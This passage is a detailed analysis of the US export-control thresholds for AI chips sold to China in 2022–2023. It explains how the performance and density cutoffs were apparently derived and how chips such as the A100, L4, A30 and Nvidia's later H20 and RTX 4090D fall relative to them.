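BIS takes the highest result, so the L40S's score comes from its 8-bit figure. At 16 bits the card does 362 trillion operations per second, which gives a slightly lower 5,793. AMD designed the MI250X for scientific supercomputers, and it reaches a similar score, 6,125, by doing 95.7 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second. The A100 gets only 1,248 in that format.

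The revision blocked the MI250X and the Gaudi 2, as Patel and colleagues wrote, but neither was entirely new to the controls. The MI250X has links as fast as those of the MI250 and would have met both conditions in 2022. The Gaudi 2 has 24 network ports of 100 gigabits per second each, which together carry 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, or exactly 600 in total. Intel, like Nvidia, designed a product around the link condition. Its version of the Gaudi 2 for China, launched in July 2023, had 21 ports, which brought the total down to 525, or 589 with the host connection. The new rule covered that version because its arithmetic was as fast as the original's.

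The L40S was a bigger surprise. Patel and colleagues reported that many people in the Taiwanese supply chain had expected to ship it to China after the long-rumoured ban on the A800 and H800. They had a low opinion of the card, and thought it appealed to buyers who saw its headline arithmetic speed and assumed it would perform like an A100. Its score is 17% higher than the A100's, but it has less than half the memory bandwidth and no fast links. The rule was now also based only on arithmetic speed, so it covered the L40S.

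BIS had planned for the revision to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that part of it applied immediately, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The order covered products that score at least 4800 and are designed or marketed for data centres, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Tom's Hardware reported in *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* that it was unclear whether the order included the RTX 4090 and the L40. Going by Nvidia's description, it included neither, because the RTX 4090 is not a data-centre product and the L40 scores below 4800.

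The US probably moved the date up to limit stockpiling. BIS had written in the preamble that a long delay before the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up, and a month's notice gave them a smaller chance to do the same. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, Nvidia told investors that the earlier date would have no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong.

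### The RTX 4090

The RTX 4090 is the hardest case for a cutoff at 4800. Officials had taken the number from a 2020 data-centre chip, and by the end of 2022 Nvidia was selling a gaming card that scored higher than that chip. The card was 10% over the cutoff, so the rule covered it once the link condition was gone.

Its score depends on a technical detail. The RTX 4090 does 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second if it also keeps the running total in 16 bits. If it keeps the total in 32 bits, the usual choice in training, the speed falls to 165 trillion. The A100 does 312 trillion in either case. The rule ignores the length of the running total, so it counts the higher speed:

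16-bit total: 330.3 × 16 = 5,285

32-bit total: 165.2 × 16 = 2,643

If the definition had required a 32-bit total, the RTX 4090 would have scored about half as much as the A100, well below the 4800 cutoff.

The next card down, the RTX 4080, scores about 3,120 and falls outside the rule. Patel and colleagues thought that one reading of the rule might cover it, because it can multiply 8-bit numbers while keeping a 16-bit total, but these multiplications count as 8-bit operations.

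The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a higher score than the A800 but was much slower in one setting of an AI benchmark from the month after the announcement. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a server of eight RTX 4090s with one of eight A800s on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on new examples. The A800 server processed about 14,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, almost five times as many as the RTX 4090 server, which processed about 2,900.

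The gaming card's memory and communication speed limit its use for training. It has only 24 gigabytes of memory, while training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 128 gigabytes for the parameters and related data alone. It also has to exchange data with other cards through the host connection, which is less than a fifth as fast as NVLink. Communication can take up to 70% of the training time on servers that connect cards this way.

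Better software has since closed much of the gap. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the model in the host computer's main memory and sends parts of it to whichever card is free. The cards then exchange much less data and spend less time idle. With this method, eight RTX 4090s fine-tuned models at least 76% as fast as eight A800s running existing software. According to the paper, an RTX 4090 costs roughly 80% less than an A100.

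The comparison somewhat overstates the gaming card's performance relative to the A800, because the new software also runs on the A800, where it is up to 1.47 times as fast as existing methods on large models. Both studies also used single servers. BIS was worried about training the most advanced models, which takes far more computation than fine-tuning and requires thousands of chips to communicate constantly. The RTX 4090 remains a poor substitute for that kind of training. Still, the work by Luo and colleagues suggests that arithmetic speed, which is all the rule measures, predicts what a determined user can get out of a card better than the 2023 benchmark implied.

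### The exemption for consumer chips

BIS tried to keep the rule from covering consumer products. According to the preamble, it exempted non-data-centre chips below 4800 so that the wider controls would not cover more and more of them in future.

The exemption keeps gaming cards clear of the lower cutoffs, but only if they score below 4800. The RTX 4090 was already above that limit, and its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, scores about 6,700. Because gaming cards get faster every generation, an exemption with a fixed limit can only delay when the controls reach them.

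BIS therefore treated gaming chips above 4800 more leniently than data-centre chips with the same score. Sellers could export the RTX 4090 to China under the same notification procedure as the lesser data-centre chips, while the L40S needed a full licence, even though the two cards share a processor die design. The gaming card needed no licence for export to countries not under a US arms embargo, even when the buyer was Chinese. CSET gives the examples of a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam and a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain. Patel and colleagues expected the government to allow exports of the card to China too, but Nvidia soon designed a slower version, the RTX 4090D, to score below 4800.

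A commenter on the 2022 rule had already warned that the US would struggle to keep the large lead Sullivan wanted if it stopped companies from selling consumer technologies worldwide. BIS evidently considered the exemption unfinished. It asked for public comments by 18 December 2023 on how to adjust the parameters to cover only chips of concern for training large AI systems, and how to define more precisely which chips are not designed or marketed for data centres.

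## October 2023: the 1600 cutoff and the density level of 5.92

### Many small chips in place of one large one

Dropping the link condition stopped sales of the A800 and the H800, but buyers could still match the computing power of a restricted chip by combining several chips that each scored below 4800. In October 2023 BIS therefore added another upper cutoff, which covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area) of at least 5.92.

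In the preamble to the revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the density threshold would stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. BIS gave no example of anyone doing this. Its press release called the threshold a way "to preempt future workarounds", so officials were probably anticipating the problem.

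An administration official gave reporters a slightly different explanation on 16 October, the day before the announcement. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, the official said the density threshold was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string chips together to get similar performance. Officials also said the threshold would capture the A800 and the H800, which it does, but both chips score above 4800, so the rule would have covered them without the density threshold.

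A chiplet is a small die that a manufacturer makes separately and then joins to others in one package. *All In*, a note on the new rule by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that manufacturers do this because it wastes less silicon than making one large die. A standard wafer holds about 66 dies the size of the A100's, or about 600 phone processor dies roughly an eighth of that size. If 20 random defects each ruin a different die, 70% of the large dies still work, compared with 97% of the small ones.

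BIS already accounted for finished chiplet products by scoring a chip or circuit board as a whole. But this doesn't catch pieces that cross the border separately. A Chinese company could have ordered small dies from TSMC in Taiwan, each scoring below 4800, and had a Chinese packaging company join them. The official may have had this in mind, but the published remarks aren't that detailed.

Density works against both versions of the workaround because dividing a chip doesn't change it. Half an A100 would score 2496 on 413 square millimetres, and its density would still be 6.04, so the rule would cover it. The rule would also cover a third of an A100, which would score 1664, but not a quarter, because its score of 1248 is below the 1600 cutoff.

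For a design as fast as the H100, which scores 15,830, the designer would have to go much further:

15,830 ÷ 9 = 1,759 (covered)

15,830 ÷ 10 = 1,583 (not covered)

Under the 4800 cutoff alone, four chips would have been enough. The workaround is still possible under the 1600 cutoff, but a buyer needs ten chips, each with its own memory and connections to the rest.

A high density is not enough to restrict a chip unless it also scores at least 1600, although officials told reporters that the rule restricts chips "if they exceed either of the two parameters", and the press release says much the same. The processor in Nvidia's RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card, has a density of about 6.1, slightly higher than the A100's. It scores only about 970, so even a version for data centres would fall outside the entry.

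### The Nvidia L4

Nvidia's L4 is the clearest example of a chip that the density line covers and the 4800 cutoff doesn't. Nvidia introduced this small server card in March 2023, mainly for running finished AI models and processing video. Its data sheet lists 485 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 242.5 trillion without it. The die measures 294 square millimetres:

TPP: 242.5 × 8 = 1,940

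Performance density: 1,940 ÷ 294 = 6.6

The L4's performance score is about two fifths of the A100's, but its score and density are above the new cutoffs of 1600 and 5.92. Exporting it to China therefore requires the same kind of licence as exporting an H100.

Patel and colleagues were surprised that the rule blocked the L4, which they considered far below what even "China hawks" wanted to restrict. Their view is reasonable for a single card, but BIS was thinking about cards in bulk. It takes 2.6 L4s to match the theoretical arithmetic speed of one A100, so a company that wanted the equivalent of 10,000 A100s could have bought about 26,000 L4s.

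How the two purchases compare depends on the work, although BIS called them "equally powerful". Each L4 reads its memory at 300 gigabytes per second, so 2.6 of them reach about 770, less than half the A100's speed. The L4 also has no NVLink and exchanges data with other cards through its host connection at 64 gigabytes per second, which would make training a large model on thousands of L4s slow. Running many copies of a small model would avoid this problem, since each card can work alone. The L4s would also use less electricity, since 2.6 of them draw up to about 185 watts and the A100 draws up to 400.

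The L4 exceeds the density line by only about 11%. Nvidia could have brought it below 5.92 by cutting its speed by about a tenth, to 1,740, but the slower card would still have exceeded one of the lower lines.

A designer could in principle also lower a chip's performance density by keeping its speed and making the die bigger. The definition seems to allow this, because BIS counts the whole area of a modern logic die, though Patel and colleagues thought it was impossible because the regulation accounts for blank silicon. At the same speed, the L4's processor would have a density just under 5.92 on a die of 328 square millimetres. The main obstacle to padding is cost, since fewer large dies fit on a wafer and a larger share of them have defects.

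### Why a score of 1600 was not enough by itself

BIS could have stopped buyers from purchasing many smaller chips more simply, by lowering the cutoff from 4800 to 1600 and leaving density out, but this would also have covered many old products. The V100 from 2017, for example, scores 2000, slightly more than the L4. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, scores about 1720.

CSET, which offers the most complete reconstruction of what officials did, thinks they probably wanted a cutoff of 1600 to reach weaker data-centre chips, which Chinese companies could use in greater quantities to train large models. By itself, this cutoff would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control. In CSET's account, BIS added the density test and the data-centre condition to exclude them.

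A comparison of the V100 and the L4 supports this account. A buyer needs about two and a half of either to match an A100, so BIS's stated purpose of preventing purchases of many smaller chips applies to both. Yet the L4 needs a licence, while the V100, with a density of only 2.45, falls outside the entry altogether. BIS must have had another reason for leaving out a chip like the V100, and its age and inefficiency are the obvious candidates.

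BIS confirmed parts of the reconstruction. It said in the preamble that it needed to control chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and that the data-centre condition was there to protect other products. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary". But CSET inferred that BIS had introduced density to spare old chips, and BIS never said so itself.

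In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House committee, CSIS researcher Gregory Allen (2025) said government sources had told him that officials knew the 2022 rule would stop sales of the A100 and H100, and inferred that Chinese customers would be left with the V100. If officials had already accepted that China would have the V100, they had little reason to restrict it a year later. However, the sources are anonymous and were describing the 2022 rule, not the 2023 one.

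The risk to gaming chips was known before the revision. An article republished by CNAS as *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse* quotes CNAS researcher Bill Drexel on the possibility that the US would base its limits on computing power alone. He considered this simpler than finding the right combination of computing power and link speed. The article warned that such a rule would have to extend to less powerful chips and might restrict graphics processors for video games, then a $40 billion market.

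The density test exempts old chips, but new gaming cards that score below 4800 are exempt only because they are not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4070 Ti, which went on sale in January 2023, uses the same die design as the L4 but runs it faster. It scores about 2,570 and has a density of 8.7, both higher than the L4's, but it needs no licence because Nvidia neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

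*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) proposes replacing the marketing test with limits on features of the chip's design. Regulators could then define a type of gaming chip that is inherently poor at AI. Across the modelled designs, adding such features to the measure of theoretical speed made the range of predicted performance up to 42 times narrower.

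The new cutoffs also covered some products that BIS probably never considered. CSET's *A Growing Yard* examined central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. BIS didn't list CPUs among the chips it meant to control, but designers have been adding circuits for multiplying matrices, which raises their TPP. CSET found that three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for China. Another 13 CPUs, all Intel Xeons for data centres, appeared to meet the lower cutoffs. These processors are new, so their density is too high for the density test to exclude them.

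### What density measures

To see why density is a proxy for how advanced a chip is, it helps to split it into two parts:

Performance density = transistors per square millimetre × TPP per transistor

How many transistors fit into a square millimetre depends mostly on the manufacturing process. How much arithmetic each transistor contributes depends mostly on the design, including how much of the die the designer gives to tensor cores and how fast the clock runs. The following figures come from Nvidia's published transistor counts and die sizes:

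| Chip | Introduced | Die area, mm² | Transistors, billions | Transistors per mm², millions | TPP per billion transistors | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 815 | 21.1 | 26 | 95 | 2.45 |
| A100 | 2020 | 826 | 54.2 | 66 | 92 | 6.04 |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | 814 | 80 | 98 | 198 | 19.4 |
| L4 | 2023 | 294 | 35.8 | 122 | 54 | 6.6 |

Performance density rose by a factor of about 2.5 from the V100 to the A100, entirely because of better manufacturing. Nvidia moved from a 12-nanometre process to a 7-nanometre one, which fit 2.5 times as many transistors, while the arithmetic per transistor hardly changed. Density rose by a factor of 3.2 from the A100 to the H100. Manufacturing contributed a factor of 1.5, and the rest came from the design, since Nvidia doubled the work each tensor core does per clock cycle.

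The L4 has a lower performance density than its age would suggest. It is made with the same generation of manufacturing as the H100, and its transistors are packed even more tightly. But its die was originally designed for gaming, and much of the silicon goes to graphics, video and cache. As a result, its performance density is only a third of the H100's and not much higher than that of the three-year-old A100. Performance density is therefore a good guide to age only among chips of a similar type.

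For a buyer, dense and less dense chips differ mainly in the electricity bill. CSET notes that more advanced chips usually use less energy for the same work, which makes training cheaper. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, and matching the arithmetic of one A100 takes about 750 watts with V100s, compared with 400 for the A100 and 185 for L4s. The V100s would also take up more servers and need more cooling. The density test therefore makes it expensive to build a large AI data centre from uncontrolled chips, but a determined government could still pay for one.

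### Where 5.92 comes from

BIS didn't explain in the preamble why it chose 5.92. The number looks strange next to the others in the entry, most of which are round or nearly so. It makes more sense after dividing all of them by 16, which converts TPP back into trillions of 16-bit operations per second:

| Number in the rule | Divided by 16 |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4800 | 300 trillion operations per second |
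| TPP of 2400 | 150 trillion operations per second |
| TPP of 1600 | 100 trillion operations per second |
| Density of 5.92 | 0.37 trillion operations per second per mm² |
| Density of 3.2 | 0.2 trillion operations per second per mm² |
| Density of 1.6 | 0.1 trillion operations per second per mm² |

All six numbers now have at most two significant digits besides zeros. The A100, at 312 trillion operations per second on 826 square millimetres, comes out as:

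312 ÷ 826 = 0.378

Cutting the A100's 16-bit density off after two decimal places gives 0.37, and 0.37 × 16 = 5.92 exactly. The 4800 cutoff can be derived similarly, by rounding the chip's 16-bit speed down from 312 to 300 and multiplying by 16. The most likely explanation is therefore that officials took the A100's 16-bit density, rounded it down and converted the result to TPP.

Rounding 0.378 up to the nearest hundredth, 0.38, would have put the line at 6.08 in the rule's units, just above the A100's density of 6.04. The A100 would still have needed a licence because of its score, but half an A100 would have escaped the upper lines, which would have defeated the purpose.

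Only the calculation from the A100's 16-bit speed gives a density cutoff of 5.92. Starting from the chip's 8-bit speed gives 624 ÷ 826 = 0.755, and rounding that down to 0.75 and multiplying by 8 gives 6.00. Rounding the A100's density of 6.04 down to one decimal place also gives 6.0.

It could still be a coincidence. A number with two decimal places has a one in 16 chance of still having at most two after being divided by 16, which is low but not low enough to rule out coincidence. The stronger evidence is that the result matches the A100's figure, rounded down, and the rule's main cutoff appears to come from the same chip.

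A rival explanation starts from the 4800 cutoff instead of from the A100's actual speed. Officials may have asked what density a chip would have if it scored exactly 4800 on a die of the largest practical size. For the answer to be 5.92, the die would need an area of about 811 square millimetres:

4800 ÷ 811 = 5.92

This is a plausible size for a large AI chip, but it doesn't match any of the obvious candidates. The A100's die area gives 5.81, the V100's 5.89 and the H100's 5.90. The largest area that standard lithography machines can print at once, 26 by 33 millimetres, is 858 square millimetres and gives 5.59. An official who wanted a round area would presumably have picked 800, which gives exactly 6. If this explanation is right, it is also a coincidence that 5.92 divides so neatly by 16.

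Both explanations are inferences from arithmetic. Rhodium Group supports the connection with the A100. It wrote that BIS set the threshold "just slightly below" the chip's density of 6.04, but it didn't say how BIS had arrived at the number or mention the division by 16. The officials quoted by Export Compliance Daily didn't discuss the derivation either.

In practice, both explanations have the same result. The A100 was already above the 4800 cutoff, so BIS didn't need a density line to restrict it. Placing the line just below the A100's density extended the 2022 policy to smaller chips. A data-centre chip that does as much arithmetic per square millimetre as an A100 now needs a licence even if it is only a third of the size.

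### Where 1600 comes from

The 1600 cutoff is harder to trace to a product. It corresponds to 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a round number, and is also a third of 4800. Officials may have chosen it for either reason, but BIS did not explain the choice.

No Nvidia data-centre chip scores just above 1600 the way the A100 scores just above 4800. The T4, a small card from 2018, scores 1,040, and the L4 scores 1,940. A cutoff of 1400 or 1800 would have treated the T4, the L4 and the main version of the V100 the same as 1600 did. As with the 4800 cutoff in 2022, the exact value mattered mostly for chips that companies had not yet designed.

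To avoid the entry entirely, a data-centre chip with a modern density has to keep its performance below 1600, or at least its density below the 3.2 level that applies to weaker chips. It takes slightly more than three chips just under 1600 to match one A100, and ten to match one H100.

Some later comparisons use 1600 as the limit without saying so. The Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the processing power of Nvidia's H200 is nine times more than the maximum permitted under the export thresholds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it scores 9.9 times the 1600 cutoff but only 3.3 times the 4800 one. However, 1600 is not strictly the maximum, because a large chip with a low density, such as the V100 with a TPP of 2000, can score higher and still need no licence.

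## October 2023: the lower pairs, 2400 with 1.6 and 1600 with 3.2

The upper cutoffs left out some data-centre chips that were slower than the A100 or did less arithmetic per square millimetre. BIS covered many of them with two lower pairs of minimums: a TPP of 2400 with a density of 1.6, and a TPP of 1600 with a density of 3.2.

### Chips for "a sufficiently well-resourced actor"

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the new structure as tiered. The upper thresholds were for the most powerful data-centre chips, and the lower thresholds were for less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

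BIS didn't say how well-resourced such an actor would have to be, but Nvidia's A30, a server card from 2021, gives an idea. It does 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia, so it scores 2640. A company that wanted the theoretical arithmetic speed of 10,000 A100s would need about 19,000 A30s, which would draw about 3.1 megawatts at full power, compared with 4 megawatts for the A100s. Their combined memory bandwidth would also be similar, since each A30 reads its memory at 933 gigabytes per second. The main handicap is communication, because NVLink can join A30s only in pairs, but a rich company could accept that for many purposes.

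After the first restrictions in 2022, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* named the A30 as the card that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would have to fall back on. A former executive of AMD China told Reuters that such companies would still work on the same projects, only more slowly, and called the restrictions "a resource impact". The lower pairs of thresholds, added in October 2023, covered the A30.

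After notifying BIS, a seller could export chips covered by the lower pairs to China. One notice was enough for repeated shipments under the same purchase order. This option did not apply to military buyers.

Analysts disagreed about how much this concession was worth. Doug O'Laughlin, in ChinaTalk's *New Export Controls!*, called the rule "pretty draconian" and thought it banned almost all of Nvidia's chips, except perhaps "the 30A series", presumably the A30. But the A40 and L40 had the same status as the A30, and the A10 required no notice. Rhodium Group called the lower tier a "grey zone", because a company designing a chip for it had to consider that BIS might change the numbers after seeing how the industry responded.

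### Where the chips of the time fell

The table shows how the 2023 rule treated the main data-centre chips below the upper lines:

| Chip | Introduced | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 2,954 | 750 | 3.9 | Covered by both pairs |
| AMD MI210 | 2022 | 2,896 | about 770 | 3.8 | Covered by both pairs |
| Nvidia L40 | 2022 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.76 | Covered by both pairs |
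| Nvidia A30 | 2021 | 2,640 | 826 | 3.20 | Covered by 2400/1.6 |
| Nvidia A40 | 2020 | 2,395 | 628 | 3.81 | Covered by 1600/3.2 only |
| Nvidia A10 | 2021 | 2,000 | 628 | 3.18 | Uncontrolled |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | Uncontrolled |
| Nvidia T4 | 2018 | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 | Uncontrolled |

The Nvidia die areas are well documented. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Launches Two Brand New Ampere Tensor Core GPUs* identifies the dies in the A30 and the A10, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* gives their sizes. The MI210's area of 770 is less certain, because it is derived from the density that Rhodium Group calculated for the MI250, which contains two of the same dies. A smaller estimate of about 724 would raise the MI210's density to 4.0 without changing the result.

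The lower cutoffs covered five chips in the table that the 2022 rule had not restricted, three from Nvidia and two from AMD. AMD's MI100 and MI210 were far below the original cutoff of 4800, so AMD could sell them in China without permission, but now it had to notify BIS. TrendForce's *How Will China Respond to Increased US Restrictions on AI Chips* (2023) correctly lists the whole MI200 series as covered, though the MI210 required only notification while the MI250 needed a full licence.

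The MI250 meets both an upper line and a lower one. Its TPP is about 5,790, above 4800, and with a density of 3.76 it also meets the 1600/3.2 pair, which has no upper limit on TPP. BIS dealt with this overlap by excluding any data-centre chip that meets an upper line from the notification procedure.

The L40 and A40 are graphics cards for servers. In its data sheet, Nvidia promotes the L40 for "visual computing", which includes drawing three-dimensional scenes, but also describes it as a product "for the data center", which is enough to satisfy the data-centre condition. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card, uses the same die design as the A40 and has a TPP of about 2,280 and a density of 3.6. It would meet the 1600/3.2 pair if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but as a gaming card it is uncontrolled.

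The TPU v3, an AI chip that Google built for its own data centres, would also have been uncontrolled. Rhodium Group gives it a TPP of 1,968 and a density of 3.04, which puts it between the V100 and the A10.

### Two ways to halve an A100

The A30 is roughly half an A100. Nvidia makes it from the same 826-square-millimetre die but leaves only 56 of the 128 groups of cores working. BIS counts the whole die, including the parts that Nvidia has switched off, so the A30's density is also about half the A100's:

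2640 ÷ 826 = 3.20

A chip made from half an A100 die would be slightly slower than the A30 but would keep the A100's performance density, so it would need a full licence. The A30 needs only a notice.

This difference makes some sense if BIS was worried about small, efficient dies that a buyer could combine cheaply. Each A30 uses as much silicon as an A100, so a manufacturer that replaced every A100 with two A30s would need twice as many dies. But some of those dies may have defects that make them unfit for the A100, so using them in A30s costs the manufacturer little. For the buyer, the amount of idle silicon doesn't affect what the card can do.

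If BIS had counted only the working part of the die, about 361 square millimetres, the A30's density would have been 7.3. The card would then have met the upper line and needed a licence instead of a notice.

### The near misses

The A10 falls outside the rule by about half a percent. Nvidia lists its speed as 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

125 × 16 = 2000

2000 ÷ 628.4 = 3.18

The card would need a TPP of 2,011, or 125.7 trillion operations per second, to reach a density of 3.2 on the same die. An exporter who rounded the card's actual density to one decimal place would get 3.2 and wrongly conclude the card was covered.

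The A40 falls just below the 2400 cutoff. Nvidia gives its speed as 149.7 trillion operations per second, and 149.7 × 16 is 2,395, so the 2400/1.6 pair doesn't apply. But its die measures 628 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 3.81, so the 1600/3.2 pair covers it. Without that pair, the A40 would have been uncontrolled, even though the A30, which is only 10% faster, would have been covered.

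The A30 is almost exactly at the 3.2 density cutoff. Its density is 3.196 when calculated from its 16-bit speed and 3.201 when calculated from its 4-bit speed of 661 trillion operations per second. The difference comes from rounding in the data sheet and has no legal effect, because the 2400/1.6 pair covers the A30 either way.

Three cards from one generation of Nvidia products thus lie within 1% of a cutoff, which suggests that officials may have worked from a list of these cards. For 16-bit operations, the cutoffs of 2400 and 3.2 correspond to 150 trillion operations per second and 0.2 trillion per square millimetre. The A40's speed is 149.7 trillion and the A30's density is 0.1998 trillion. Both are closer to these cutoffs than the A100 is to the upper ones.

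However, both cards fall below the cutoffs they are supposed to explain, whereas the A100 meets the upper cutoffs, which are slightly below its figures. If officials had used the A40 as the reference chip for 2400, they would presumably have rounded its score down rather than up, so that the card met the cutoff.

Another possibility is that officials wanted to leave the A10 unrestricted. A density cutoff of 3.2 does this, but only barely. A cutoff of 3.5 would have separated the A10 from the A40 much more safely, so an official who cared about either card would have had good reason to choose it.

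A simpler explanation for the numbers, which involves none of these cards, is that 2400 is half of 4800 and 3.2 is twice 1.6. With enough chips on the market, some will fall close to any threshold, and CSET examined more than 100 relevant chips when the rule came out. The 13 Intel Xeon processors that CSET identified later probably meet the lower thresholds by accident. The near misses are therefore weak evidence that officials looked at Nvidia's server cards of 2020 and 2021, and they don't show what officials intended for any of them.

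Every covered chip in the table dates from 2020 or later, and two of the three uncontrolled ones are older, which fits CSET's view that BIS used density to spare old chips. The exception is the A10. It draws up to 150 watts, so the two and a half A10s that match one A100 draw about 375 watts, slightly less than the A100 itself. Matching an A100 with A40s, which BIS did cover, takes about 625 watts. A company that could afford to buy cards in bulk would therefore use less power with uncontrolled A10s than with either of these covered chips.

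### The largest uncontrolled chip

The top speed of a data-centre chip that meets none of the four lines depends on the size of its die, because spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon lowers the performance density.

A chip with a TPP between 1600 and 2400 is uncontrolled only if its density is below 3.2. To get as close as possible to 2400, it therefore needs a die larger than:

2400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres

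From 2400 upwards, the density has to be below 1.6. A chip just under 4800 would need more than:

4800 ÷ 1.6 = 3,000 square millimetres

The same calculation gives the limit for any other size:

| Total die area, mm² | Highest uncontrolled TPP | Share of an A100's TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | just under 1600 | 32% |
| 500 to 750 | just under 3.2 × area | 32 to 48% |
| 750 to 1,500 | just under 2400 | 48% |
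| 1,500 to 3,000 | just under 1.6 × area | 48 to 96% |
| Above 3,000 | just under 4800 | 96% |

A single ordinary die cannot be made large enough for the last two rows. Lithography limits die size, as *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) explains, and standard machines can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. That is enough for a die of 750 square millimetres but not one of 1,500. The practical limit for one die is therefore a TPP just under 2400, about half that of an A100 or 15% that of an H100.

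The limit on die size also makes the density figure of 1.6 irrelevant to single-die chips. Even on the largest printable die, a TPP of 2400 gives a density of 2.8, so the 2400/1.6 pair works as a plain cutoff at 2400 for these chips.

The 1.6 density cutoff matters only for products with several dies. For example, two V100 processors bonded to one circuit board would together have a TPP of 4000 and a density of 2.45. Neither processor is controlled by itself, but on CSET's reading of the rule, the board would count as one product and the 2400/1.6 pair would cover it. Intel's large Xeons also combine several dies and probably meet the same pair.

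A manufacturer could in theory join four very large dies into a package with an area above 3,000 square millimetres and a TPP just under 4800. The package would contain nearly as much silicon as four H100s but have less than a third of the performance of one H100. Two separate chips, each with a TPP just under 2400, would provide the same total performance with half the silicon, so there is little reason to build the four-die package.

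Even a single chip with a TPP near 2400 looks wasteful at first. At the H100's density of 19.4, a designer could reach a TPP just under 1600 on about 82 square millimetres. A chip just under 2400 needs more than 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, which is nine times as much silicon for 50% more performance.

A company that already makes a large die can avoid the controls by slowing the chip's arithmetic. If Nvidia reduced an H100 to a TPP just under 2400, its 814-square-millimetre die would give a density of 2.95, and the chip would be uncontrolled. None of the four cutoffs would require Nvidia to slow the chip's memory or links, and Nvidia soon took advantage of this in the H20.

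## November 2023 to 2024: new chips built just under the lines

On 9 November 2023, 23 days after BIS announced the revised rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the H20, L20 and L2, three replacement data-centre chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia already had samples, and Patel and his co-authors expected mass production within a month. In late December Nvidia added a gaming card, the RTX 4090D.

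The analysts had thought that the US had closed every conceivable loophole. They now wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density, and the scores bear this out:

| Chip | Older product with the same die | Die area, mm² | TPP | Density | Nearest cutoff | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | H100 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.91 | TPP of 2400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | L40 | 609 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
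| L2 | L4 | 294 | 1,544 | 5.25 | TPP of 1600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | 609 | 4,707 | 7.73 | TPP of 4800 | 1.9% |

Each chip is just below a different cutoff. The three data-centre chips fall below all four cutoffs in the entry, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence or even a notice to BIS. The RTX 4090D has a density far above 5.92, but as a gaming card it only has to score below 4800.

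### How Nvidia slowed the chips

Designing a new die usually takes years, so Nvidia used dies it was already making and reduced what they could do. The RTX 4090D is the simplest case. Its die has 144 groups of cores, of which 128 work in the RTX 4090 and 114 in the RTX 4090D, according to TechPowerUp. The clock speed is the same, so the score falls in proportion:

5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707

HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 D Full Specs* lists a speed of 588.3 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same result. Nvidia could have left 116 groups working, and the chip would have scored 4,789, still under the 4,800 cutoff.

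HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* reported that Nvidia had limited overclocking of the card, even on versions built by its partners. This may be because a clock just 2% faster would take the card past 4800, and those partners often sell cards with faster clocks. Nvidia also gave the card its own device identity, so that a buyer could not install the RTX 4090's firmware on it.

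Chinese customers paid the original card's launch price, 12,999 yuan or about $1,840, for 11% fewer cores. (TechNode's *Nvidia launches Chinese version of RTX 4090 to bypass US regulations* (2023) puts the reduction at 12.8%, but going from 16,384 cores to 14,592 is a cut of 10.9%.)

For the H20, switching off cores was only a small part of the change. The H100 SXM has 132 working groups of cores and the H20 has 78, which is 41% fewer. If Nvidia had changed nothing else, the chip would still have scored far too much:

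15,830 × 78 ÷ 132 = 9,354

To get from there to 2,368, Nvidia must also have slowed each remaining tensor core to about a quarter of its normal speed.

The L20 combines the same two methods. It has 368 tensor cores, according to FPSBench's *GPU Comparison*, while Lenovo Press lists 568 for the L40, which does 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Scaling the L40's speed down to 368 cores gives a score of about 1,880, close to the L20's 1,912. But the L40's tensor cores run at half the speed of those in the L40S, which uses the same die. With 368 cores at the L40S's speed, the L20 would score about 3,800 and need a licence.

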